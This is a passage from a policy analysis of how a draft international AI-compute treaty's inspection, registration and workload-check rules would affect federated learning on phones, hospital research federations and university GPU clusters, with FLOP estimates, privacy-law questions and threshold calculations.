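3. In each pair, one phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.
4. The server adds up the numbers it receives. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel.

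| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +62 +17 | 84 |
| B | 3 | −62 +80 | 21 |
| C | 9 | −17 −80 | 12 |

The numbers sent add up to 117, which wraps around to 17, the same as 5 + 3 + 9. The server can't recover A's 5 from the 84, because any update could have produced 84 with a different pair of masks. In a real system, each phone does this for every parameter. If a phone loses its connection partway through, its masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the phones share pieces of their secrets in advance so that the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks.

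Xu and colleagues described more than twenty Gboard models, two of which used secure aggregation. In their version, the server adds the noise for differential privacy to the sum of the phones' model updates.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide the size of the model. Each phone sends one masked number per parameter, so the server can count the parameters. It can also count the phones that took part and the training rounds. A regulator with access to the server's records could tell a 10-million-parameter keyboard model from a 10-billion-parameter chatbot without seeing anyone's update.

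### What a monitor could see

The effect on privacy depends on where the monitoring takes place and what it collects:

| Place | Compatible with the privacy guarantee | Would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Software version, running time, number of operations | Typed text, updates before masking, the masks themselves |
| Network | Size, time and destination of uploads | Decrypted training data or unmasked updates |
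| Server | Number of parameters, phones and rounds; totals with noise | Individual updates; totals before the noise |

The items in the middle column can still be intrusive. For example, a record of when a phone uploads shows when its owner is at home. But these items don't expose what the person typed, which is what the guarantee protects.

Individual updates are only lists of numbers, but they could still reveal private information to an inspector. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) was written by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, with Spain's data protection agency. It considers federated learning less risky than pooling everyone's data, and notes that attackers can usually reconstruct only a fraction of the training data, if any. However, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was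 in the training data. Developers therefore have to assess case by case whether updates are personal data.

The EDPS describes the report as factual and not as a policy position, and the report does not discuss limits on AI training. But by its reasoning, a European regulator who collected individual updates to check for illegal training could end up holding personal data, with the legal duties that involves. The report recommends combining federated learning with protections such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. A monitor on the phone could bypass these protections by copying the data before they apply.

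Repeating a training run to check it, one of the verification methods in the MIRI draft, would also cause problems. In the older system, the data is on millions of phones and may have changed since the original run. In the newer one, the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in Daly and colleagues' example. A second run with fresh noise would also weaken the privacy guarantee, because someone could learn more about the data by comparing the two results than from either alone. For this reason, Google's software does not allow restarts from rounds whose results it has already released. An inspector given the original random numbers could reproduce the run exactly, but could also subtract the noise.

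A regulator needs much less information to enforce a rule based on FLOP. The server already has the number of parameters, and the phones could report how many tokens they processed as one more masked number. If a little noise were also added to the total, the regulator could apply the 6ND formula without learning how much any one person typed.

Monitoring that did break the guarantee could reduce quality somewhat for users, because developers would have to rely on older data. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules limited Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier until its developers adopted differential privacy. Ji and colleagues found that Apple's app-selection model had drifted from users' current habits. After the model was trained on recent data from phones, users were asked to choose between apps 15.6 percent less often in a two-week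 test on about 15 million devices, but the share of tasks completed rose by only 0.07 percent.

### Traffic monitoring and false alarms

An uncompressed update takes about four bytes per parameter, so a Gboard model with 10 million parameters produces updates of about 40 megabytes. Without reading the encrypted contents, a monitor might see the phone download a model at night, pause and then upload a similar amount. A phone that backs up its photos also sends large files at night, when it is charging and on Wi-Fi.

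Network traffic patterns can reveal what kind of model is being trained through federated learning. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) simulated several participants on one computer and trained classifiers on the traffic. For all 23 test recordings, the best classifier correctly identified whether the neural network was convolutional (common for images) or recurrent (common for sequences).

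*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea over Wi-Fi with two laptops and a small Nvidia computer, monitoring the traffic for about five minutes at a time. When the test included model designs that the classifier had not seen in training, it still identified all the convolutional networks, but only about 85 percent of the cases it labeled convolutional were correct. It missed about a fifth of the recurrent networks, though every case it labeled recurrent was correct.

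These results don't show that traffic monitoring could find illegal training. The classifiers sorted federated learning by the design of the network, which is weak evidence of the total FLOP or who is behind the project. The Wi-Fi observer also had an advantage over an internet provider because it could separate devices by their hardware addresses, whereas a provider usually sees a whole household's traffic mixed together.

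Update size would be a more useful clue than timing, since a model with 10 billion parameters has an uncompressed update of 40 gigabytes. But based on a recent large run, Rahman assumes that developers can compress updates 150-fold with little loss, which would reduce this one to about 270 megabytes, similar to a few minutes of phone video. He rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as "very low" against both companies and governments, partly because developers can vary the timing and volume of their traffic without slowing training.

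Even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because illegal training is far rarer than ordinary uploads. Suppose a monitor covers a billion phones and wrongly flags one in a thousand, which is 1 million false alarms. Even if it also flags every machine in an illegal network of 10,000, 99 percent of its alarms would be false. The error rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured one for a national network, but it is far lower than the rate in the Wi-Fi test.

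The harm from a false alarm would depend on the follow-up. Checking a server address takes little effort, but identifying a subscriber and examining a phone would be a serious intrusion. The traffic records would also be useful to attackers. Shuvo and colleagues point out that someone who can tell which model a device is training can choose attacks suited to that model. The researchers also used this information to slow training by restricting the connection.

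A regulator could reduce false alarms by ignoring traffic to Google's and Apple's known servers, but this would help the largest companies most. A small keyboard project on rented cloud servers shares its provider's addresses with thousands of other customers, so exempting those addresses would exempt the other customers too. Google's newer system further reduces Google's risk of being flagged, because phones upload their data once instead of exchanging updates during the training run. Small projects that still use ordinary federated learning would continue to produce the traffic pattern that raises suspicion.

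### Confidential federated computation

Google's newer system is an example of confidential federated computation. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server's processor and memory that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce attestation: a signed statement of which software is running inside. The process has five steps:

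1. Google publishes the training program, along with digital fingerprints of the software that runs it, in a public log. Together they form an access policy for the data.
2. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the policy is in the log. It also checks the software of the service that manages the encryption keys.
3. The phone encrypts its training data and ties it to that policy.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to protected hardware running the software that the policy names.
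5. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases the result. Google never sees the original data.

The log only allows additions, so Google can't quietly replace an entry later. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier version of the design, in which an independent non-profit organization runs the log. Anyone can read the log, even if they don't have a participating phone. In the older system, by contrast, a phone's owner could inspect the software on it with a lot of effort but had no way to check what the server did.

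This is strong evidence about privacy because it shows which programs can decrypt the data, and outside experts can read those programs to check that they add enough noise. But Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security weaknesses. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), some kinds of tampering with the log can be detected only if readers compare their copies or independent witnesses check it. The surrounding system must also make sure that every relevant event gets into the log.

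The evidence is weaker on how much computation took place. Google's programs can load settings while they run, and these settings don't appear in the log, so a reader may learn that a program trains a model but not the model's size or the number of rounds. A regulator could ask developers to write fixed maximums into the published program. Attestation would then show that the run had to stay within them, but it wouldn't cover the company's other machines.

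Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a similar gap. It runs trained AI models on protected servers when a request is too demanding for the phone. Apple has released part of the system's source code, and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, confirmed that answers did not depend on earlier requests, as the privacy promise requires. But the language model's properties remain opaque to outsiders. A company can give good evidence that it protects its users' data without disclosing the facts a compute regulator needs.

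### Cost and small projects

In Google's live test, the newer system trained the English model in three weeks instead of two months, with a privacy budget a third as large. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes several years of research and product work on federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy before the newer system was in use. Google has not published the total cost of this work.

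A small project would need servers with suitable processors, a key service that keeps working when one machine fails, and software that outsiders can rebuild exactly from its source code. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), about a Meta system that collects statistics from phones, notes that protected hardware gives up some performance for security, and recommends keeping the protected code as simple as possible so that people can check it. A project could start from Google's published code and rent protected machines by the hour. It would still need someone to maintain the system and respond when researchers find a flaw in the hardware.

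Google has so far trained only on CPUs in this system. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need GPUs and faster communication between the protected machines, which would cost more. Nvidia's H100 supports this kind of protection, but gaming cards generally don't, so a project that relies on volunteers' graphics cards could not provide the same evidence for those cards.

Small projects also find it harder to protect privacy because they have fewer users. Xu and colleagues calculate that with 6,500 phones per round and a population of about a million, the same phone has to take part again within 153 rounds, which makes strong privacy difficult to achieve over 3,000 rounds. A keyboard for a minority language may never have a million users, so its developers would have to either add more noise, which makes suggestions worse, or offer a weaker privacy guarantee. Attestation would confirm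 which guarantee the program provides, but it can't make up for having too few users.

If a regulator exempted federated learning only with attestation, Google could probably meet the requirement, but many smaller developers could not. An exemption limited to training on "data that stays on the device" would exclude Google's newer system, even though outsiders can check it much better than the older one. Neither attestation nor on-device data needs to be a condition for a model of 10 million parameters. A statement of the model's size, the number of rounds and the amount of text is enough to show that the run is thousands of times below the reporting threshold, and a spot check of the server's records could confirm most of these figures.

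## Hospital federations under training-run inspection

Hospital models are bigger than keyboard models, and the law protects patient records more strictly than most other data. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, which limits AI training, a hospital project that grew large enough would have to open its records to American and Chinese inspectors. The medical imaging projects hospitals have run so far are thousands of times too small for this requirement to apply, but medical language models could be large enough.

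### Brain scans from 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumor that starts in the brain, but it affects only about 3 in 100,000 people, so a single hospital sees too few patients to train a reliable model. Pati, Baid and colleagues trained one on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents, as reported in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022). The project, Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS), produced a model that outlines three regions of the tumor on an MRI scan, which helps doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy.

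Scans from 16 of the sites were already public. The other 55 kept theirs, and the researchers left six of these out of training so that they could test the model on unfamiliar patients. Each hospital needed one graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory. The 49 training hospitals used federated averaging, with a server at the University of Pennsylvania, and went through their scans once per round. The researchers stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42.

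The researchers measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with those of experts. For the tumor core, the part that matters most to a surgeon, the federated model scored 33 percent higher than the starting model, which had been trained only on the public scans. But it was not significantly better than the combination of four models that large cancer centers had each trained on their own patients.

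Setting up the federation took a lot of work. Security officers at the hospitals interviewed the organizers and reviewed the source code. Technical staff tested networks and hardware, and radiologists learned a common way of marking tumors. One hospital's faulty markings were found only after training had finished. Pati and colleagues warn that without automated tools this effort will remain "a huge roadblock" for such studies.

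### Twenty institutions in a pandemic

A COVID-19 project coordinated by the chipmaker Nvidia moved faster. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours later. Twenty institutions on four continents contributed 16,148 cases.

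The researchers judged each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who needed more oxygen above one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the 24-hour prediction, models that hospitals trained alone averaged 0.795 on their own hospital's patients and 0.667 across all the hospitals. The shared model averaged 0.920.

Nvidia and its partners recruited the institutions between March and May 2020 and began preparing data in June. They carried out 140 training runs from August to October and published the model at the end of October. Each institution went through its own ethics review, except for a group of Massachusetts hospitals that shared one board. When the paper appeared, no regulator had approved the model for treating patients.

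The hospitals contributed very uneven amounts of data. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists one site with 2,994 cases and another with 24. Eleven of the 20 sites had fewer than 500 cases and together supplied only 12 percent of the data. Small hospitals tend to gain the most from taking part. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records from 21 Brazilian hospitals and reports that the large improvements over local training were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

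A rule that imposes a fixed cost per site could give coordinators a reason to drop small hospitals. A coordinator who had to arrange an inspection at each EXAM institution could drop the eleven smallest and still keep 88 percent of the data. The model would then not learn from those hospitals' patients, who may differ from patients elsewhere.

### How few projects reach patients

FeTS and EXAM are unusual because hospitals actually trained together. Many studies only simulate a federation by splitting one dataset on a single computer. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found that 8.8 percent used real distributed sites and 17.6 percent tested their models on outside data. Heart disease research does somewhat better. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) found that nine of 22 studies used real data from several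 sites and eight relied mainly on simulation.

Clinical use is also rare. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026), a systematic review, found that only 13 percent of the studies it reviewed reported real-world deployment. It attributes the gap to organizational, legal and human obstacles that do not appear in simulations.

These figures show that most projects never get past the obstacles they already face, though they don't measure how much staff time a hospital could spare for a new compliance duty. The FeTS organizers had to build many of their own tools, and a typical research group has no chipmaker to coordinate its partners. Even a modest extra duty could therefore end a project, so it matters which projects Article IV would cover.

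### Imaging models and language models

Article IV exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP from reporting and approval. Neither study published its total compute, but a rough estimate is enough to compare with that threshold. One can multiply the number of images by the operations needed for each. The 6ND formula does not work for image networks, because they apply the same parameters many times across a picture.

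In each FeTS round, the model trained on one block of each of about 4,580 patients' scans, or some 334,000 blocks over 73 rounds. A network of this type needs very roughly 2 trillion operations for a forward pass over one block, and three times that with the backward pass:

C ≈ 334,000 × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is one five-thousandth of the reporting threshold. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, the run would still be free.

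EXAM used even less compute. Its image network needs about 7 billion operations per X-ray, and each run made 200 passes over some 11,300 training cases. With a full backward pass, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per run. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers repeat training with different settings, so an inspector might add up all 140 runs. The total would still be only 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

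For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the 6ND formula gives the number of tokens that would reach the threshold:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 240 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP

If each patient's notes contained 20,000 tokens, 240 billion tokens would be the notes of 12 million patients. A federation could reach the threshold with fewer patients by training on the notes several times or adding medical journals.

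| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Under Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| EXAM, one run | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Free |
| FeTS | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
| EXAM, all 140 runs | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
| Adapting a 7-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model with 240 billion tokens | 1 × 10²² | Report and approval |
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 24 billion tokens | 1 × 10²² | Report and approval |
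| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 240 billion tokens | 1 × 10²³ | Banned from about this point |

A hospital federation would be most likely to exceed the threshold by adapting a large existing model. At 20,000 tokens per patient, the notes of 1.2 million patients would total 24 billion tokens, and a group of big hospitals could have that many. Such a project would also be subject to the draft's lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP.

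Hospitals can reduce the computation by training only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (2026) describes a federated version of this method, FLoRA. The data still has to pass through the whole model, so training an adapter saves only about a third of the computation. It reduces communication far more, because the hospitals exchange only the adapter.

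Federated training at this scale is still mostly a plan. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026) suggests that hospitals could use federated learning to train future large models, but notes that researchers have tested it on simpler ones and that differences between hospitals and the amount of communication required make it hard to scale. Other recent work still uses conventional patient data. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (2026), for example, used the records of 22,234 people at six sites to predict deaths, tuberculosis and cancer. The federated models did nearly as well as models trained on pooled data and much better than models trained on a single site's data.

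### Small runs on fast chips

A run below 10²² FLOP can still fall under the draft's cluster rule, because a federation's machines, like Folding@home's, work together over a network. Twenty hospitals with one H100 each would exceed the limit of 16, even if they trained a model as small as EXAM. The limit averages 323 TFLOP/s per site across the 49 FeTS training hospitals. The older 11-gigabyte cards that met the project's minimum are well below that speed, but some recent cards exceed it.

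Scher and colleagues suggest moving small groups of chips to a shared data center. If hospitals had to do this, they would have to send their patient data there too, which is what they chose federated learning to avoid. A government could instead declare each hospital's server room a monitored facility, but the technical body could still demand fewer locations.

This part of the draft is the most likely to affect hospitals soon, because whether it applies depends on the chips they buy, not the size of their models. An exemption for training runs below 10²² FLOP would spare the hospitals, if someone could check how much compute each run used.

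### Getting approval for a larger run

Suppose twenty hospitals in several countries want to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on slightly more than 240 billion tokens. Article IV would then require the following:

1. Before training starts, each government reports the run to the draft's technical body. The report includes all training code, all training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
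2. The body's staff receive supervised access to the data. If they consider the access insufficient, they can refuse the run.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must approve in writing, and either can demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can monitor the run, request copies of the model and order a pause.

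The If Anyone Builds It treaty has a simpler procedure that does not require on-site consent. A run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Governments can appeal against excessive delays.

Hospitals would find step 1 difficult because federations change while they train. EXAM added its last group of patients in September, a month after its training runs began, and the number of participating sites varied with their internet connections. Under Article IV, the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance. The draft does not specify whether a new hospital, with thousands of records, counts as a small change.

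The number of runs would also be a problem. EXAM's developers averaged more than one run a day. If a language-model project made 140 runs above the threshold and each needed its own approval, inspectors would have to stay for the whole project. Treating the runs as a single search would reduce the paperwork, but their combined FLOP could then exceed the level at which the draft bans training.

### Where the training facility is

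The draft refers to "the training facility" in the singular. That fits a data center, but a federation trains at every hospital and combines the results at a server elsewhere, so the phrase could mean either a hospital or the server.

If **the server** counts as the facility, inspectors need to visit only one place. They can read the shared code there and see the model's size, the number of rounds and the list of participants. But they cannot see the patient data, which never reaches the server, or confirm what each hospital's computer is doing. They may not be able to see individual hospitals' updates either. FeTS, for instance, combined them inside protected hardware, and other projects use secure aggregation.

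If every hospital is a training facility, inspectors can examine the data and the machines, but they have to visit every site. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to make 20 visits for a project the size of EXAM, or 49 for one the size of FeTS, before training could begin. One slow or refused visit would delay training at all the hospitals.

Politics could also stop a project. EXAM included the Self-Defense Forces Central Hospital in Tokyo and the Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, which belongs to Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center. A project with the same members would need Chinese inspectors inside a Taiwanese military hospital. The draft allows less intrusive methods for monitoring chips at sensitive sites, but Article IV has no such provision for approving training runs.

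A more practical rule would define the facility as the coordinating server and let inspectors visit a few hospitals chosen at random. The main weakness is that a computer could do other work between visits or report less computation than it performed. Inspectors might accept that risk for a 7-billion-parameter model just above the reporting threshold, since the run would have to be about a hundred times larger to be banned. They would have more reason to visit every site for a run close to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft applies the same procedure to both.

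### Patient records and foreign inspectors

Pati and colleagues list the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU data protection law GDPR among the obstacles to collecting scans in one place. Federated learning reduces this problem, but Article IV would bring some of it back by giving outsiders access to all the training data.

HIPAA would probably not block the inspections. It allows hospitals to disclose records without a patient's consent when another law requires it, and Congress could pass such a law to carry out the agreement. However, HIPAA mainly regulates healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would not bind a foreign inspector who had seen the records. The agreement would need its own penalties for misuse.

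The GDPR treats health data as a special category that organizations may process only on certain grounds, such as a substantial public interest defined in EU or national law. Inspectors' access must also be proportionate to its purpose. Transferring records out of the EU requires a further legal basis, and European regulators count remote viewing from outside the EU as a transfer. Inspectors could reduce the transfer problem by reading the data on site. *Putting the I in AML* (2026), a review of AI in leukemia care, says that even model updates raise unsettled questions under the GDPR when a federation crosses borders.

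The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that will govern most reuse of health records from 2029, provides for a similar form of access. Researchers with a permit will analyze records in a secure environment and take out only anonymous results. Permits are limited to listed purposes, such as scientific research or public health. Checking compliance with an AI agreement isn't one of them, so EU legislators would have to add it or create a separate legal basis.

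All three laws could therefore allow inspections, but European legislators would have to act first, and courts could still find access to every record disproportionate. Hospitals would also have to return to their ethics boards, because the existing arrangements were not made with government inspectors in mind. Most EXAM institutions had permission to use records without asking each patient, and FeTS patients had consented to research.

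Scher and colleagues anticipated the privacy objection. Under their draft, staff would view data only under supervision, with logged access and protections against copying. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. The notes list personal health information among the things these restrictions should protect. A hospital could also replace an on-site review with "secure mechanisms" that the technical body has approved.

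These safeguards address the fear that inspectors would copy whole databases well, but they don't prevent an inspector from reading about an identifiable patient. Hospitals can limit this risk for scans. FeTS removed names and other details from the files, and removed the skull and face from each image so that nobody could reconstruct a patient's appearance. Removing every identifying detail from doctors' notes is much harder, because a rare illness or an unusual accident may identify someone. Since imaging models are too small for Article IV, inspectors would mostly ask to see the records that are hardest to anonymize.

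The model itself could also leak patient data. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can request copies of the model during and after training. Language models can memorize passages from their training text, so a copy could contain parts of a patient's notes. The draft also has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China. *If Anyone Builds It* is more protective, since its agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation.

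The draft's wording allows a less intrusive check. The technical body could approve a program that each hospital runs on its own records. The program would count the tokens, look for types of text that do not belong in a medical project and report only the totals. Inspectors could then read a small sample with the names removed. They would learn less about the data than by reading all of it, but 240 billion tokens are too many to read in full.

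### Approved techniques

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body would maintain. The draft doesn't name any. Federated averaging, which both FeTS and EXAM used, is an obvious candidate. But it is closely related to DiLoCo, and another article restricts research into decentralized training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

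Hospitals often need more than the basic method because their scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. Shi and colleagues describe one alternative, SplitAVG, which divides the neural network between the hospitals and the server. In a test on brain tumor scans from different institutions, it scored 84.6 percent, against 83.2 percent for a version of federated averaging with some shared data. A hospital group that wanted to use such a method for a large language model would first have to get it added to the list.

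The same draft explicitly permits and encourages research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A better way to combine updates from dissimilar hospitals could be both medical research and an improvement in decentralized training. The technical body's research division would decide how to classify it. Until then, a cautious university might avoid the work even for models far below the reporting threshold, because the research restriction has no minimum size.

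### The exception for medical technology

Article IV allows the technical body to make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, two-thirds of a 15-member council would have to agree, so no single country could block an exception.

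A medical project qualifies only if the body creates an exception that covers it. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the body can presume approval. For runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it can permit and oversee training that the draft would otherwise ban.

The first form would help hospitals less than it seems to. The presumption applies to approval by the technical body, but the American and Chinese inspectors must separately consent in writing. Nothing in the article explicitly waives that requirement or the duty to disclose data when an exception is granted. A hospital federation with an exception might therefore still have to open its records and wait for two foreign inspectors. An exception would be more useful if it replaced full data access with a token count and a sample, and on-site consent with a deadline after which training could begin.

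The second form carries the greater risk. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ FLOP at about 2.4 trillion tokens. At 20,000 tokens per patient, that would take the notes of 120 million people, so developers would almost certainly add general text, producing a general language model with extensive medical knowledge. If "medical technology" meant any model with a medical purpose or some medical training data, a developer could get permission for a model the draft is supposed to prevent.

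A narrower test could be based on what the finished model can do, with exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP limited to models that produce one fixed type of output. The FeTS network, for example, takes in a brain scan and marks each point as belonging to one of three tumor regions or none. It can't write software or plan an experiment, however much computation was used to train it. A language model can produce any text, and training it on hospital notes does not remove what it learned elsewhere. This test would allow much larger imaging models without the need to examine anyone's motives.

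Medical language models would need a different rule, because they produce the same type of output as general ones. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, they could have simpler inspections and a test of their general abilities after training, which the notes to the draft already allow for in this range. Above that threshold, a medical label gives an inspector little reason to treat a model differently from any other language model of the same size.

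## University clusters under registration and workload checks

Universities are easier to regulate than volunteers or hospital federations in one respect, because most of their AI chips are in known machine rooms and nobody has to argue about whether scattered computers form one cluster. It is harder to check what the chips are used for, because researchers train AI models on the same machines that run climate and protein simulations. Nearly all of this training is small and would be legal under every proposal.

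### From four GPUs to a national machine

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most relied on their own institution's machines, and very few rented cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which appears to cite the same survey, adds that 85 percent had no cloud budget. The survey spread through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so its respondents may not represent the whole field.

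Those four GPUs are usually part of a larger system. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes laboratories that share a few GPUs, from gaming cards to data-center A100s, and campus or regional clusters with a few hundred data-center GPUs. National machines are larger still. For example, Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 560 computers with four A100s each, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025).

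Researchers' access to computing power is uneven. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 German universities run their own cluster, but only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences do. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language technology and found that a small group had much of the reported GPU capability. A registration rule could therefore cover the shared machines that most researchers depend on without covering their own hardware.

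### Two registration lines

The 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The requirement applied only to clusters with internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to Ansari. Rahman gives 300 gigabits, the figure in a 2024 draft rule that would have implemented the order. At 16-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second is the combined speed of about 101,000 H100s. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at 16 H100s, about 6,300 times lower.

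Three university clusters are examples of what lies between the two. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, describes Indiana University's Carbonate and Big Red 200. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), uses data from MIT's TX-Gaia. The speeds below are based on Nvidia's 16-bit ratings, with ranges to cover different versions of the older chips.

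| Hardware | GPUs | H100-equivalents | High-bandwidth memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical researcher's share, if A100s | 4 | 1.3 | 160–320 |
| One H100 server | 8 | 8 | 640 |
| One B200 server | 8 | 18 | 1,536 |
| Carbonate | 104 V100s, 16 P100s | 12–14 | 1,900–3,600 |
| TX-Gaia | 448 V100s | 51–57 | 14,336 |
| Big Red 200 | 256 A100s | 81 | At least 10,240 |
| Polaris | 2,240 A100s | 706 | 89,600 |

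Polaris had less than 1 percent of the speed at which the executive order required reporting, so universities could ignore that rule. An ordinary campus cluster with a few hundred recent GPUs would be several times over the threshold in the MIRI draft.

The most surprising entry is the single server. Nvidia rates the B200, from its Blackwell generation, at 2,250 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. In the units of the draft, eight of them have a Total Processing Performance of 8 × 2,250 × 16 = 288,000, and the limit is 253,440. Seven B200s would stay just below it, but manufacturers normally sell them in eights. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zero. The draft excludes that shortcut.)

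GPUs count toward the limit regardless of who owns them. Scher and colleagues give "three eight-way H100 HGX servers residing in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster. Two such servers have exactly 16 H100s, which is the limit, so one more GPU in the building would put them over. Two professors with separate grants could therefore create a covered cluster without connecting their machines. A department would need an inventory of everyone's GPUs to know whether the rule applied.

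### How a fixed threshold drifts

The number of chips needed to exceed the MIRI line has fallen with each generation:

| Chip | Announced | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Chips needed to exceed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 127 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 51 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 17 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8 |

Crossing the threshold also gets cheaper. Rahman cites an estimate that computing speed per dollar grows by 37 percent a year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so at that rate the same speed would cost about $104,000 in 2030, which many single research grants could cover.

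Raising the registration threshold every year would spare universities but weaken the rule. A cluster at the current limit needs two years to reach the ban level, and a cluster twice as fast would need only one, however little it cost. The MIRI draft would slow the drift of small laboratories over the threshold by restricting the design of faster AI chips. Without that restriction, a national registry would have to either cover more and more small laboratories or let unregistered clusters grow. The draft's notes consider only a lower threshold, of 8 H100-equivalents, which four B200s would exceed.

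### Testing the memory threshold

Rahman proposes adding a memory threshold to the MIRI definition, so that a cluster would also count if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He proposes this because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can hold a large model while staying below a speed limit. In his simulations, the added threshold cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and raises the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly half.

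He calls the collateral burden "minimal", but he bases this on a figure of 4,000 gigabytes, which is probably a mistake. He adds that such clusters usually have 17 or more AI chips, but 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each have only 1,360 gigabytes in total. It takes 50 A100s to reach 4,000 gigabytes, and 51 would already exceed the speed limit. A memory test at 4,000 gigabytes would therefore cover almost no A100 clusters that the speed limit doesn't already cover.

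The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes covers many more university machines. A department would have to register if it had 17 of the 80-gigabyte A100s, instead of 51. Carbonate, whose 120 GPUs were designed in 2016 and 2017, is below the speed limit but above the memory limit. Universities still use chips of that age, and the workshop report lists V100s among the GPUs that laboratories share.

Some newer servers also exceed the memory limit. Rahman's list of unaffected equipment includes servers with 640 gigabytes, the correct total for eight A100s or H100s. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists 141 gigabytes for an H200 and 192 for a B200. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes and stays below the limit, but one with eight B200s has 1,536 and exceeds it. Nvidia gives 1,440 gigabytes for its own B200 server, which is also above the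 limit. The claim of minimal burden therefore holds for 2022 servers but not for the next generation, in which a single server can exceed the limit.

Covering a few hundred extra clusters would do little harm if universities only had to fill in a form once a year. But Rahman proposes the test as an amendment to the MIRI draft. Under that draft, a covered cluster must be in a declared facility, so a small one may have to be moved, and its owner must accept continuous checks.

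### Article VII on a campus

Under Article VII of the draft, operators may have to declare their workloads, and the technical body can have some of them rerun to verify the declaration. Inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras and require controls on the chips, including a remote off switch. If inspectors still cannot tell whether the chips are being used for something prohibited, the university has to switch the hardware off.

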